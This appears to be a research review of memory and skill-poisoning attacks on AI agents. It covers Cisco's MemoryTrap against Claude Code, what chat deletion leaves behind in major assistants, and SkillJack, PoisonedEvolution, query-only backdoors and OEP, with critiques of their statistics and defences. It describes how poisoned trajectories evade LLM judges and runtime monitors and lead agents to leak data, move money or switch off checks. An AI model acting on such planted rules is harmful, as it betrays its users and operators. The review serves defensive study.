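The attack's success depended heavily on how the database stored each task. When the database kept the raw history, the agent carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of later tasks. The rate was about 12% when a model first wrote a reflection on the task, and between 3% and 15% when a model condensed the task into reusable experience. The rewriting evidently removed most of the injected text or made it ineffective. This suggests that the recovery rates in AfterDeleteBench, where the summaries are verbatim, are too high to apply to summaries in general.

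Yang and colleagues reply that even 15% shows that rewriting is no defence, since an agent can turn a malicious action into a permanent rule. That is fair, but their results do not show how long such a rule would last or whether an operator could find it. A rewritten rule might well be harder to find than a verbatim copy, because it would not share distinctive wording with the attacker's page. The instruction was also long and conspicuous. A shorter one designed for a summarising agent might do better, as the attack with the linking sentence did in the extraction experiments.

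Yang and colleagues write that a compromised shopping agent would stay compromised until someone purged its memory, but they never purged a memory, removed a known record or took down the hostile page in their experiments. The 100% figure therefore describes only survival as the window drops old text, not survival after an operator intervenes.

Judging by how the attack works, emptying the window should stop the sliding-window version, because the agent would no longer have an instruction to return to the page. Removing only one of several copies would not stop it, because the next visit would replace the missing copy. Unlike most memory attacks, this version also depends on the source page staying online. If the page went offline, visits would add no new copies, and the existing ones would eventually drop out of the window, unless the agent had restated the instruction in its own notes.

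Taking down the page would not remove the copies in the database. An operator could find them quickly if the software had saved the source address with each entry, because nearly all the copies came from one site. Yang and colleagues recommend attaching this kind of provenance to memory entries. They also tried three prompt-based defences, such as telling the model to treat outside text as data, but the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time against each one.

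### MemoryTrap and the settings outside the package

Some of what an attack leaves behind may be outside the memory store. Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco demonstrated this in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on a developer's computer and can read files and execute commands. A Cisco researcher calls the attack MemoryTrap in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post on the site of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

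The attack starts when a developer asks Claude Code to set up a project from an untrusted repository. The agent notices that the project needs some packages and offers to install them. Many JavaScript packages run a script during installation, usually for legitimate set-up work. Once the developer approves, the hostile package's script runs with the developer's own permissions. This entry point is an old one, and Cisco does not claim otherwise. The new part is what the script changes:

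- It overwrites the memory file of every project on the computer. In the version that Habler and Chang tested, the software loaded the first 200 lines of such a file into the system prompt, where the model treated them as rules from the user.
- It edits the global settings so that a command, known as a hook, runs before every prompt. The software adds the hook's output to the model's context in all projects.
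- It adds a line to the start-up file of the user's command shell. Each time the user launches Claude Code, this line turns automatic memory on again, even if the user had disabled it.

Habler and Chang first ran a harmless test in which the poisoned memory required the agent to start each answer with a certain phrase, and the agent complied every time. They then planted false security rules and asked where to store a secret key for an outside service. The agent advised putting the key directly in a source file that the team shares, and gave no warning. These were demonstrations, without a success rate over repeated trials or a comparison with an unpoisoned agent, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the advice is so far from normal practice.

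Habler and Chang do not report removing the package, but what would remain is easy to infer from where the changes are. All of them are in the user's home directory, outside the package and the repository, so deleting the package or the whole project would leave the other projects' memory files, the hook and the shell setting unchanged. Cisco describes the attack's effects as lasting across projects, sessions and restarts of the computer.

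If the developer emptied the memory files but missed the hook, the hook's output would still enter the context before every prompt. If the developer removed the hook and switched off automatic memory but left the shell setting in place, that setting would switch automatic memory back on at the next launch, and the model would read any memory file that was still poisoned. The script also overwrote the user's own notes, so the user would need a backup to restore them.

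In response, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code. According to Cisco, this significantly reduces the problem because the memory files no longer have the same authority over the model. The Cisco researcher who wrote the OWASP post calls it the right fix "for the path we found". Neither account describes the update as deleting poisoned memories, hooks or shell settings already on a computer, so a developer who installed the hostile package before the update should still look for all of them.

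Anthropic also told Cisco that it regards the user of the computer as fully trusted. Scripts that run as that user may change settings and memories by design, and users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This position is common in computer security, since a hostile script with the user's permissions can already do nearly anything the user can. In Anthropic's view, then, the hook and the shell setting were not bugs to be fixed. But a memory file looks like a set of notes, and few people would think to inspect one after removing a bad package.

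In an April 2026 interview with Help Net Security, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Habler said that a poisoned memory could also pass to other users and to subagents, helper agents that the main one starts. Habler and Chang's published demonstration covers only one user's projects on one machine, but spread to other people is plausible where teams share memories or configuration files. Habler's advice in the interview includes tracking the origin of every memory and having a procedure to quarantine corrupted data quickly.

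### What deleting a chat does in the major assistants

Most people use an assistant whose memory is on a company's servers, so they have to rely on the controls the company provides. According to the help pages for most major assistants, deleting a chat can leave behind what the assistant learned from it. Someone who deletes a suspicious chat, perhaps one in which the assistant read a hostile web page, might not realize this. The help pages describe how the companies intend their products to work, which may differ from what the products actually do.

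As of August 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a new and an older version of Claude's memory, which handle deleted chats differently. In the new version, Claude saves memories under separate topics during a chat, and they remain after the user deletes the chat or it expires. The user can read and delete each memory in the settings. In the older version, which the page still describes for Enterprise plans, Claude writes a summary of the user's chats and updates it every 24 hours. Deleted chats drop out of this summary within a day.

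In the older design, as in the rebuild that Saleh and colleagues tested, removing a source also changes the summary made from it. In the new design, the user has to make that change. The new design may still be easier to inspect, because a false memory appears under its own topic instead of somewhere in a long text. But a user who is used to the old behaviour could delete a poisoned chat and leave the poisoned memory in place.

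In ChatGPT, too, a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to delete both, and to check the memory summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. If a user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from any chats still in the history. A poisoned chat that the user forgot to delete could then produce the same false memory again.

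Two ChatGPT controls are easy to mistake for deletion. The option to stop mentioning something makes it come up less often but leaves the source in place. Disconnecting an app prevents ChatGPT from reading it in future, but past chats that used its content remain. OpenAI states that the memory summary may omit details that ChatGPT remembers, so a false memory could be missing from the summary and still affect an answer. After a saved memory is deleted, ChatGPT stops using it for personalisation, but OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

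Microsoft 365 Copilot treats saved memories differently from details it infers from the chat history. Microsoft stated in May 2026, when the feature was still in preview, that saved memories stay until the user deletes them, even if the chat that produced them is gone. Copilot drops inferred information within seven days if the user deletes every chat in which it appeared. If the user repeated a false statement in a later chat, deleting only the original chat would not be enough. Microsoft tells users on a separate page that to make Copilot forget something completely, they should delete the saved memory and also clear what Copilot inferred, which they can do by turning off the chat-history setting.

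According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, information that a user asks Gemini to remember is kept in a separate list in the settings, where the user can edit or delete it. The page does not cover whether deleting the chat also removes the information from that list. Deleting a chat does delete the documents and apps created in it and the record of the activity, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. Until Google is more specific, the safe course for a Gemini user who deletes a chat is to check the saved list as well.

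Cleaning up is even harder for a company with many users. Microsoft does not apply an organisation's retention rules to Copilot memory, so a policy that deletes all chats after three months leaves the saved memories behind. Changes to memory do not appear in the audit log either, but administrators can use Microsoft's compliance tools to find and delete individual memories. Under the new version of Claude's memory, an organisation's owners can export memory entries but cannot edit those of a particular user. If a poisoned document had planted a false entry in the memories of fifty employees, the owners would have to ask each of them to find and delete it, or turn memory off for the whole organisation. Anthropic says that turning it off permanently deletes everyone's memories.

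## SkillJack: skills that still trigger after their source records are deleted

A false memory left in ChatGPT or Claude is usually a sentence that the user can read and recognise. A skill is harder to judge because it is a working procedure, and its harmful step can look like part of the job. In August 2026, Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab tested whether agents would turn poisoned trajectories into such skills, and whether the skills would still trigger after the trajectories were deleted. Their 80% persistence rate is the ratio of eight tasks to ten, and the deletion left the agent's skill library intact.

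### From a trajectory to a skill

In symbols, loading ($\pi_L$) and transforming ($\pi_T$) turn an item $e$ from the experience store $\mathcal{E}$ into a skill $s$, which has a name, a description and code:

$$s = \pi_T(\pi_L(e)).$$

The software then persists the skill in a library $\mathcal{S}$, from which the router $\pi_R(q, \mathcal{S})$ selects skills for a new request $q$.

The attacker can get a poisoned item into the experience store, for example through content that the agent reads, a pool of task logs that several agents share, or a tampered dataset. The attacker can't write to the skill library, change the extraction code or decide which skill the router selects. For a poisoned skill $s_p$ to succeed, three things have to happen together, with probability

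$$\Pr[\,s_p \in \pi_R(q,\mathcal{S}) \;\wedge\; D(s_p) = \text{benign} \;\wedge\; \text{exec}(s_p, q) \in \mathcal{B}\,].$$

The attack succeeds only if the router selects the skill, a detector $D$ passes it as benign, and running it produces a behaviour in the harmful set $\mathcal{B}$. Ying and colleagues did not measure the probability of all three happening together. They studied detection and routing in separate experiments, and no skill ran against a live service. They also fed the trajectories directly into the extractors, so they did not test how often an outsider could get a complete trajectory into someone else's store.

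SkillJack targets two existing research systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill. *SkillX* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds a library from successful trajectories at three levels: a plan for the whole task, procedures for its subtasks, and notes on how to use single tools. *Anything2Skill* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns trajectories and documents, such as manuals and logs, into structured skills that list steps, constraints and conditions of use. Operators have good reason to want such systems because they can improve an agent's performance. Anything2Skill's skills raised the agent's success rate from 64.7% to 82.3% in a test on GitHub's command-line tool, and SkillX improved a weaker model by around ten points on several benchmarks.

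### Why extraction hides intent

Ying and colleagues wrote 150 trajectories in the format of AppWorld, a simulated environment with nine apps and 457 functions that an agent can call. In 65 of them, the agent does something harmful for a reason that sounds legitimate. Of these, 20 leak data, 15 gather access that the user never granted, 15 move money, and 15 contain a backdoor that acts only under a certain condition. Another 65, paired with the first set, contain the same kinds of action in openly malicious wording. The last 20 are clean. A single model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, handled extraction, routing and the agent's reasoning, and also judged whether each trajectory or skill was malicious or benign.

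| System | Framing of the trajectories | Trajectories that produced a skill | Trajectories the judge flagged | Skills the judge flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillX | Plausible | 100% | 98.5% | 11.4% |
| SkillX | Openly malicious | 100% | Not reported | 27.0% |
| Anything2Skill, document mode | Plausible | 41.5% | 100% | 44.4% |
| Anything2Skill, document mode | Openly malicious | 0% | 100% | No skills |
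| Anything2Skill, conversation mode | Plausible | 10.8% | 100% | 28.6% |

A second detector, which searched the text for risky patterns, showed a similar drop on SkillX. It flagged 44.6% of the plausible trajectories but only 11.0% of their skills.

SkillX made skills from nearly every trajectory. Anything2Skill's document mode accepted 27 of the 65 plausible trajectories and none of the openly malicious ones, so the attack succeeded there only when it was framed plausibly. In conversation mode, only seven trajectories produced a skill, because the extractor treats only the user's words as evidence and the harmful actions were in the assistant's turns. This accidental protection would probably fail against an attacker who could influence the user's turns.

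Extraction can hide intent because it discards context. SkillX first compresses a trajectory into a short plan, leaving out false starts and other steps that seem incidental. It then uses the plan to write a separate skill for each subtask, with a name, notes on inputs and outputs, and the pattern of tool calls. The details that made the original sequence suspicious may now be spread over several files with ordinary names. The SkillX paper by Wang and colleagues also describes two quality filters. One removes skills that would be hard to reuse, and the other removes skills that call non-existent tools or use invalid parameters. A skill that pays an attacker through a real payment function would pass both.

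Plausible framing explains only part of the effect. When Ying and colleagues ran the same files for Anything2Skill, the judge flagged all 65 openly malicious trajectories. It flagged only 27.0% of the skills that SkillX made from those trajectories.

The fall from 98.5% to 11.4% probably overstates the loss in detection, however, because the first figure counts trajectories and the second counts skills. On SkillX, the 65 plausible trajectories became 264 skills, about four each. One trajectory described sending a user's song library to an outside address as a backup. From it, SkillX made one skill that retrieves all the songs and another that e-mails song details to a backup. The first skill is harmless by itself, so a perfect judge would flag the trajectory but only the second skill, and its detection rate would fall from 100% to 50%.

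Ying and colleagues do not report how many of the 264 skills contained a harmful action. If each trajectory passed its action to exactly one skill, a perfect judge would flag 65 of the 264, or 25%. The actual judge flagged 30, which would be at most 46% of the harmful skills. That is close to the 44.4% for Anything2Skill's document mode, where 27 trajectories produced only 30 skills. A judge that misses more than half of the harmful skills is still a poor safeguard, but the loss would be far smaller than the headline figure suggests.

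Extraction may also have removed some of the harm along with the evidence of it. One of the example skills creates a payment in the Venmo app. The skill is dangerous if its code contains the attacker's account, but if the extractor replaced that account with a blank for the user to fill in, it is an ordinary payment skill and the judge was right to pass it. The published examples leave out the code for safety reasons, so they don't show which happened.

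### What the judge sees

To find out what sways the judge, Ying and colleagues showed it different parts of the same kinds of skill. With samples of 30 plausibly framed skills from SkillX, it flagged 36.7% when it saw only the code and 10.0% when it also saw the name and description. In counts, that is 11 skills against three. The results for the 30 Anything2Skill skills point the same way:

| What the judge saw | Anything2Skill skills flagged |
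|---|---|
| Code or instructions only | 46.7% |
| Name and description | 33.3% |
| Name only | 23.3% |
| Complete skill | 26.7% |

So a harmless-looking label can lead the judge to pass code that it would otherwise flag. Ying and colleagues conclude that the metadata, not the code, drives the evasion. That conclusion is too strong, because the judge passed nearly two-thirds of the SkillX skills even when it saw only the code. The Anything2Skill gap between complete skills and code alone, 8 against 14, is also small enough to be chance.

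The SkillX result still gives reviewers a practical reason to read a skill's code before its description. The trajectory presented the theft as a backup, so the model that wrote the names and descriptions had no cue to call it theft. Chen and colleagues make the related point in their survey that a skill's current name or author does not establish that its behaviour is legitimate.

### Ten tasks before deletion, eight after

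The deletion test ran each of 25 attack-oriented tasks under three conditions. In the first, the poisoned trajectory was in the model's context, as if the agent had just retrieved it. In the second, the router chose from the library of extracted skills. The third repeated the second after the experimenters had deleted the source trajectories. The paper reports percentages, and the counts can be calculated from them.

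| Condition | Tasks that triggered | Share of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned trajectory in context | 17 | 68% |
| Skills | 10 | 40% |
| Skills, after deletion of the trajectories | 8 | 32% |

The persistence rate is therefore 8/10, or 80%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97%. This interval assumes that the eight tasks were among the original ten, which the paper does not show. If the two sets of results were independent, an approximate interval for the ratio would be 38% to 169%, so the data would be compatible both with deletion stopping most of the attack and with deletion having no effect.

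Ying and colleagues state the finding more strongly, saying that 80% of the attacks that triggered through skills still fired after the source records were deleted. That claim requires matching the results task by task, but they publish only totals. Attacks triggered through skills on 10 of the 25 tasks before deletion and on 8 after, and those two sets could have anywhere from zero to eight tasks in common. The share of the original attacks that still fired could therefore be anywhere from 0% to the reported 80%.

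A bigger problem is that the design nearly guaranteed persistence. By the description of the second condition, the router chose from the skill library without reading the trajectories. Deleting them changed nothing that the router used. Ying and colleagues define persistence as a non-zero chance that the skill is still in the library once its source is gone:

$$\Pr[\,\Pi(e_p) \in \mathcal{S} \mid e_p \notin \mathcal{E}\,] > 0,$$

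where $\Pi(e_p)$ is the skill that the pipeline made from the poisoned item. Any system that deletes records without deleting their skills meets this definition, and no experiment is needed to establish it.

On this reading, we would expect ten tasks out of ten, so the loss of two is surprising. The paper does not explain it. One possibility is that the trajectories influenced the second condition in a way the description omits, in which case deletion did help. Another is that the model's output varied between runs, so that the router chose a different skill or the judge gave a different verdict. If exactly two tasks changed their result by chance, both would change in the same direction half the time.

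The judge's verdicts may have been unstable. In the extraction experiment, it flagged the output of 12 of the 27 trajectories that Anything2Skill's document mode accepted. When later given the 30 resulting skills complete, it flagged eight. Unless the two experiments presented the skills differently, the judge changed its verdict on at least four of those 12 outputs. Ying and colleagues could have measured this variation in the deletion test by running the second condition twice without deleting anything.

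#### The missing baseline

The appendix also lacks a never-exposed control, since its section on results by category only refers back to the figure in the main text. Ying and colleagues had 51 clean skills and could have run the 25 tasks with those alone. They could also have deleted the trajectory in the first condition, leaving an agent with no poison from either source. That run would have shown how much of the retrieval-dependent attack ended with deletion and provided a baseline for the skills.

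The baseline matters because of how they scored the tasks. A task counted as triggered when the selected skill met a "policy-violation proxy", which combined the pattern detector and the LLM judge. Nobody checked whether money moved or data left the simulated environment. An ordinary skill can look risky by this standard. The SkillX paper by Wang and colleagues includes a routine example that logs in to Spotify after reading the user's stored passwords. That call is on a list of risky patterns that Ying and colleagues published for one of their defences. If the scoring used similar patterns, a clean library would have triggered on some tasks too.

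If a clean library had triggered on five of the 25, the corrected persistence rate would be (8 − 5)/(10 − 5), or 60%. With eight triggers, it would be zero. Both baselines are hypothetical, but the published data are consistent with either.

The scoring also seems odd for an attack that aims to avoid detection, because the detectors that decide whether a skill has triggered are the same ones it is supposed to evade. Read literally, the scoring counts a harmful skill that both detectors miss as a failure, and it can count a harmless skill that they flag by mistake as a success. The judge may have seen the user's task along with the skill when it scored a trigger, which would make the two uses less contradictory, but the paper doesn't specify this.

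#### One system out of two

The deletion test covered only SkillX, with one model. Testing Anything2Skill would have been more informative because it keeps links to its sources. According to Pan and colleagues, each extracted skill comes with a support record containing the source's identifier, the location of the passage and an excerpt. An experimenter could delete a source with and without using these links to find the skills extracted from it, then compare the results. Deleting the source alone would leave the excerpts in the skill store, which complicates the comparison.

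Pan and colleagues got their best results when the agent used both the skills and passages from the original documents. Such an agent can get the same poisoned content from a document or from a skill derived from it, so deleting the document still leaves the skill. SkillX merges similar skills, so one skill may combine a poisoned trajectory with several clean ones. Deleting that skill would also remove useful instructions.

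Deleting trajectories is still unlikely to clean a skill library, because neither system's published design includes a step that removes a skill when its source is gone. The SkillX update adds, modifies or keeps skills. The experiment supports the qualitative claim, as far as it needs support, but 80% is not a usable estimate of how much of an attack would remain after a clean-up.

### How often the router picks a poisoned skill

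Ying and colleagues tested routing on SkillX with 32 attack-oriented tasks and 15 clean ones. The selected skills met the policy-violation proxy on 18 of the attack-oriented tasks (56.2%). The rate was highest for gathering access (six of eight), followed by backdoors (five of eight), leaks (five of nine) and unauthorised transfers (two of seven).

Of the 356 skills in the library, 305 (about six in seven) came from poisoned trajectories, so a router choosing at random would usually have picked one of them. In a working agent, clean skills would far outnumber an attacker's, and the rate would presumably be lower. At least 41 of the 305 must have come from outside the plausible set, which yielded only 264 skills. They probably came from the openly malicious set, so the 56.2% does not describe the disguised attack alone.

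It is unclear, too, whether Ying and colleagues tested SkillX's usual router. They say that they ran the routing component unchanged, that it uses progressive disclosure, in which the model reads more about a skill only as it needs to, and that it required no embedding model. But in the SkillX paper, Wang and colleagues describe software that finds skills by embedding similarity and puts the selected ones into the prompt all at once. The project's code page, zjunlp's *SkillX*, lists this one-time loading as an advantage over progressive disclosure. The code that Ying and colleagues used may differ from the published description, but until someone explains the mismatch, the routing and deletion results may not apply to SkillX as its designers describe it.

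On Anything2Skill, poisoned skills triggered on 58 of 65 attack-oriented tasks (89.2%), but the test setup favored the attack. All 30 skills in the bank came from poisoned trajectories, so the retriever could not return a clean one, and the 65 tasks were the ones in the plausible trajectories. The retriever matched words in the task to words in each skill's name, description and instructions, and then the judge assessed the result.

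The same retriever returned a poison-derived skill for 19 of 20 clean tasks (95%), so it was hardly selective. This figure counts retrieval only, without the judge's verdict, so it isn't directly comparable with the 89.2%. On SkillX, three of the 15 clean tasks (20%) led to a skill that met the proxy.

These accidental selections would suit an attacker who wants to collect as much data as possible, but not one who wants to divert one kind of payment, because each stray use gives the user a chance to notice. They may also help an operator after a clean-up, since ordinary test requests may reveal a broad skill more readily than they would reveal a memory that depends on a trigger phrase.

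The study came closest to observing behaviour in a small check on generated code. Ying and colleagues put skills into the prompt for four poisoned tasks and two clean ones, then searched the agent's code for dangerous calls. They found them in three of the poisoned tasks and neither of the clean ones. This suggests that the agent can follow a poisoned skill once it is in the prompt. But the check skipped the router, and the researchers did not run the code against external services.

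### When two defences did worse than one

The defence study used the first 15 attack-oriented tasks on SkillX to test two defences, separately and together. In one, an LLM reviewed each skill before it entered the library and blocked those it classified as unsafe. In the other, a runtime monitor compared the agent's actions with 16 patterns and blocked any that matched.

| Defence on SkillX | Tasks that still triggered, out of 15 |
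|---|---|
| Review of extracted skills | 1 |
| Runtime monitor | 0 |
| Both | 2 |

The review blocked only 28 of the 305 poisoned skills (9.2%), yet just one task still triggered. The scoring may explain this, since LLM judges both decided which skills to block and helped decide which selections counted as triggers. The review may have removed the skills that the scoring would have counted. Harmful skills that the reviewing judge didn't recognise could have stayed in the library without showing up in the result.

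Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor's perfect score is also uncertain. With zero triggers in 15 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 22% at the 95% confidence level. They did not measure how often the monitor blocks legitimate actions. It probably would block some in AppWorld, since one of its patterns matches the password lookup in the routine Spotify login, and this might stop the agent from logging in.

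Ying and colleagues suggest that the combined result occurred because the defences interfered with each other. When the review removed a skill, the router selected a different one for the same task, and the actions that followed did not match any of the monitor's patterns. They present this as a hypothesis that needs larger experiments, but it could well happen in practice, which is a good reason to test defences together.

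Chance explains the counts at least as well, since a difference between zero and two tasks in 15 could easily be random. Interference also can't explain why the combination did worse than the review alone. Adding a monitor to a reviewed library can only block further actions, so the count should have stayed at one or dropped to zero, but it rose to two. Unless the researchers scored the runs differently, some part of the process gave different results from one run to the next. Slightly more variation of this kind would be enough to turn ten triggers into eight in the deletion test.

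On Anything2Skill, 17 of 20 tasks still triggered with the original 16 patterns, because extraction had rewritten the harmful actions in neutral operational language that the patterns did not cover. The researchers added 38 patterns for the new wording, which reduced the count to four, or to one when combined with the review. They acknowledge that they wrote these patterns after seeing the failures. The test tasks were the 20 clean ones, so the numbers mainly measure protection against accidental selection. If an attacker's trajectories led to different wording, the defense might need another list of patterns.

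Ying and colleagues did not test reviewing trajectories before extraction as a defense. Their judge flagged 64 of the 65 plausible trajectories at that stage, which makes it the most promising place for a check in this study. How practical the check would be depends on how many of the 20 clean trajectories the judge would also have flagged, which the paper does not report. Ying and colleagues instead recommend recording which trajectories each skill came from, so that deleting a trajectory prompts a review of everything made from it.

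## Harmful lessons with no single record to delete

Someone has to find a bad trajectory before deleting it can prompt a review of the skills made from it. In SkillJack, each poisoned trajectory contained a harmful action, and a judge that read the trajectory before extraction nearly always recognised it. Other attacks give the operator less to find, because a harmful rule may come from several records that would rarely have produced it on their own, or from records that are each correct and mislead only when a model generalises from them.

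The shop's refund agent could learn a bad rule this way. Suppose it handles fifteen refunds below 50 euros and pays each one immediately, as the shop's policy allows. Each log includes a note that attributes the good result to not waiting for a manager. The extraction model then writes a skill for fast refunds but leaves out the 50-euro limit. The next week, the agent pays out 400 euros without approval. An auditor who checked the fifteen refunds one at a time would clear them all. Deleting any one log would leave fourteen with the same lesson, and the skill would still be in the library.

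The survey by Chen and colleagues notes that, in general, stored information can start out harmless and become unsafe when the agent applies it beyond the conditions under which it was valid. A step's success in one task is evidence that it was useful there, but it doesn't give the agent permission to use that step everywhere.

### Three trajectories in a batch of thirty

*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PoisonedEvolution, an attack that spreads a harmful lesson over several trajectories. Its main target is SkillClaw, a system in which many users' agents share one skill library. After a batch of tasks, a model compares the logged sessions with the existing skill and refines it, creates a new one or changes nothing. SkillClaw sends the result to all users. The attacker is an ordinary user, or several fake ones, who can read the skill and contribute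 $k$ of the $n$ trajectories in a batch. The attacker can't see the other trajectories or edit the library.

For the attack to work, the poisoned trajectories must get past any filter, the model must select the repeated behaviour as a lesson, and the behaviour must survive when the model merges and rewrites the material. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because such systems are supposed to ignore accidents and one-off habits. The attacker therefore makes the behaviour look like the reason the task succeeded. In each trajectory, the agent meets an obstacle, performs the behaviour, and then completes the task. The tasks and wording vary, but the behaviour stays the same.

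In the main test, three of the 30 trajectories in each batch were poisoned, and the model updated a spreadsheet skill. The table shows how many of the 25 trials in each cell produced a new skill containing the attacker's behaviour.

| Model that updates the skill | Send data out | Delete files | Change the package source | Switch off checks | Total of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 22 | 7 | 24 | 70 |
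| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21 | 23 | 18 | 25 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 23 | 24 | 23 | 94 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 21 | 25 | 24 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

Overall, 546 of 600 trials (91.0%) produced a poisoned skill. The column headings overstate what the models accepted, because the researchers used harmless stand-ins for safety. The file deletion covered only a temporary test folder, and the "checks" were toy settings. A model that agrees to delete files in a temporary folder might refuse to delete a user's source files. The researchers also switched off two optional quality checks in SkillClaw. They measured only the text of the skill, so no agent carried out any of these behaviours.

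The number of poisoned trajectories seems to matter more than their share of the batch:

| Poisoned trajectories | Batch size | Share | Trials with a poisoned skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0 of 5 |
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 25 of 25 |

The attack succeeded in 20% of trials when one of 30 trajectories was poisoned and in 88% when three of 100 were, although the poisoned share was almost the same. A second poisoned example seems to make the behavior look like a pattern rather than an oddity.

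Chen and colleagues deleted no trajectories, but the table gives a rough idea of what a partial clean-up might achieve. Suppose an operator finds one of three poisoned trajectories, deletes it, restores the old skill and runs the update again. With the two that remain, the attack still succeeded in 84% of trials. The operator would have to find two of the three to bring the rate down to 20%. Restoring the old skill is essential because SkillClaw's updating model starts from the current skill and tends to leave it unchanged when the evidence is weak. If the poisoned skill stayed in place, an update after the deletion would probably keep the harmful step.

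The search gets harder over time. Once a poisoned skill is in use, other users' agents follow it, and their trajectories show the same behaviour ending in success. A later update could treat these trajectories as independent evidence for the skill. The experiments stopped after one update, so the size of this effect is unknown, but an operator who cleans up a month later may have to check trajectories from users with no connection to the attacker.

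The attack's success depended heavily on how the trajectories explained the outcome. The attack succeeded in 8 of 25 trials when the behaviour appeared at a single point with no link to the result, in 11 when it was split into fragments across the trajectories, and in all 25 when it was presented as the cause of success.

The same approach worked less well on *Trace2Skill*, where it succeeded in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%). There the attacker supplied failed tasks and made the missing behaviour look like the reason for the failure. Deleting files was plausible enough as the missing step to succeed 82.7% of the time. Switching off checks had been the most successful behaviour on SkillClaw but succeeded only 18.7% of the time here, presumably because having too many checks rarely causes a spreadsheet task to fail. A filter tuned on one system could therefore miss the behaviours that succeed most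 often on another.

The researchers tested a defence that accepts a new pattern only if it has support from at least three users and three distinct groups of sessions, with no single source supplying most of it. It also gives less weight to near-identical text. The defence blocked all 25 poisoned updates in a trial where the poison came from one group, and it accepted the one clean, diverse update tested. One clean case is very weak evidence of how often the defence would block useful lessons, and an attacker with several accounts could imitate the required variety. Still, the approach suits this problem better than reading trajectories one by one, because the warning sign is where a pattern's support comes from.

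### Requests that make the agent produce the evidence

The PoisonedEvolution attacker writes the poisoned trajectories, whereas the attacker in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) only submits tasks, and the victim's own agent produces the trajectories while doing them. The requests contain worked examples showing when an extra action is right and when it is wrong, and they lead the agent to state the rule before applying it. The extraction model then finds the same explicit rule in the logs of many different tasks.

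The resulting skill is also more selective, because it adds the unwanted action only when a trigger appears in the task. In one scenario, a spreadsheet agent makes the edit the user asked for and also replaces the payment account on the invoice. The researchers tested harmless equivalents, such as adding a marker to an answer.

Each experiment gave the skill system 40 trajectories, half of them with the trigger. The researchers then tested the new skill on unseen tasks, without the worked examples. With a Qwen model, the agent completed the task and performed the extra action on 45.6% of triggered tasks under the SkillOpt skill system and 51.1% under Trace2Skill. With GPT-5.5, the rates were 70.0% and 70.6%. Writing the rule directly into a skill produced a rate of 51.7% with the Qwen model, so access to the skill library would have helped the attacker little.

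These results are easier to interpret than most because the study includes a never-exposed control. Agents whose skills came only from clean trajectories never performed the extra action. The reported rates may understate how often exposed agents performed it, since a task counted only if the agent also did the ordinary work correctly. With the Qwen model, the agent completed only 50.0% and 52.2% of the triggered tasks, and it performed the extra action on nearly all the tasks it completed.

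The attack also works with far fewer poisoned trajectories than half a batch, which would be a lot for one user to supply. On SkillOpt, it succeeded 51.7% of the time with 20 triggered trajectories out of 40, and 39.4% with five. Removing three-quarters of the poisoned trajectories before extraction might therefore leave about three-quarters of the effect, but this is an inference from separate runs in which clean trajectories filled the rest of the batch, not from a deletion test.

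To test persistence, Luo and colleagues updated the poisoned skill up to five more times with harmless trajectories. The attack's success rate stayed between 42.2% and 46.7%, with no steady decline. They did not test deleting the poisoned trajectories, but if each update read only new ones, deleting the old ones would have changed little. Like the upkeep of ordinary memories, later updates could not be relied on to correct the skill.

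In this attack, the agent states the rule in the log, so a defender who learned the trigger could find the poisoned trajectories in one search. There are many to remove, but each looks suspicious on inspection. The next two attacks are designed to avoid leaving records that look suspicious.

### Plausible cases with a misleading moral

A travel-booking program normally searches for flights and books one. Suppose a user gives it several accounts of trips that ended in disaster because nobody had checked the weather. The program reviews them and writes itself a rule to check the forecast before every booking. The rule is sensible for a beach holiday, but it wastes time and money when the traveller has to attend an indoor meeting whatever the weather. Similar rules in medicine or arithmetic can produce wrong answers.

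*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack called obsessive experience poisoning. The attacker submits cases through ordinary conversation. Each case describes a task, a method for handling it, and a severe but believable consequence of using a different method. The method is meant to be right for its own unusual case and wrong for most others. No case contains an instruction to misbehave, and the agent writes the harmful rule itself.

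The researchers' description of the cases as locally correct needs qualifying. Of the ten cases they planted in each experiment, eight described failures and only two described successes. The disasters are also invented, so a reviewer who checked would find that no hurricane had stranded the customer, even if the advice to look at the forecast was reasonable.

The main tests used GPT-4o on maths problems, medical exam questions and tool-use tasks. An attack on the maths or medical questions succeeded if the agent gave a wrong answer it would not have given otherwise. An attack on the tool-use tasks succeeded if the agent took unnecessary steps.

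| Measure or condition | Maths | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote a harmful general rule | 77.4% | 68.3% | 85.1% |
| Attack succeeded on later tasks | 59.1% | 52.0% | 71.9% |
| Attack succeeded, cases without the consequences | 14.6% | 10.3% | 17.5% |
| Attack succeeded, agent read the cases but wrote no rule | 47.1% | 34.3% | 64.9% |

The third row shows that the tasks and solutions have little effect without the consequences. Most of the effect comes from the account of what would otherwise have happened, so the poison is less evenly spread over the record than the attack's description suggests.

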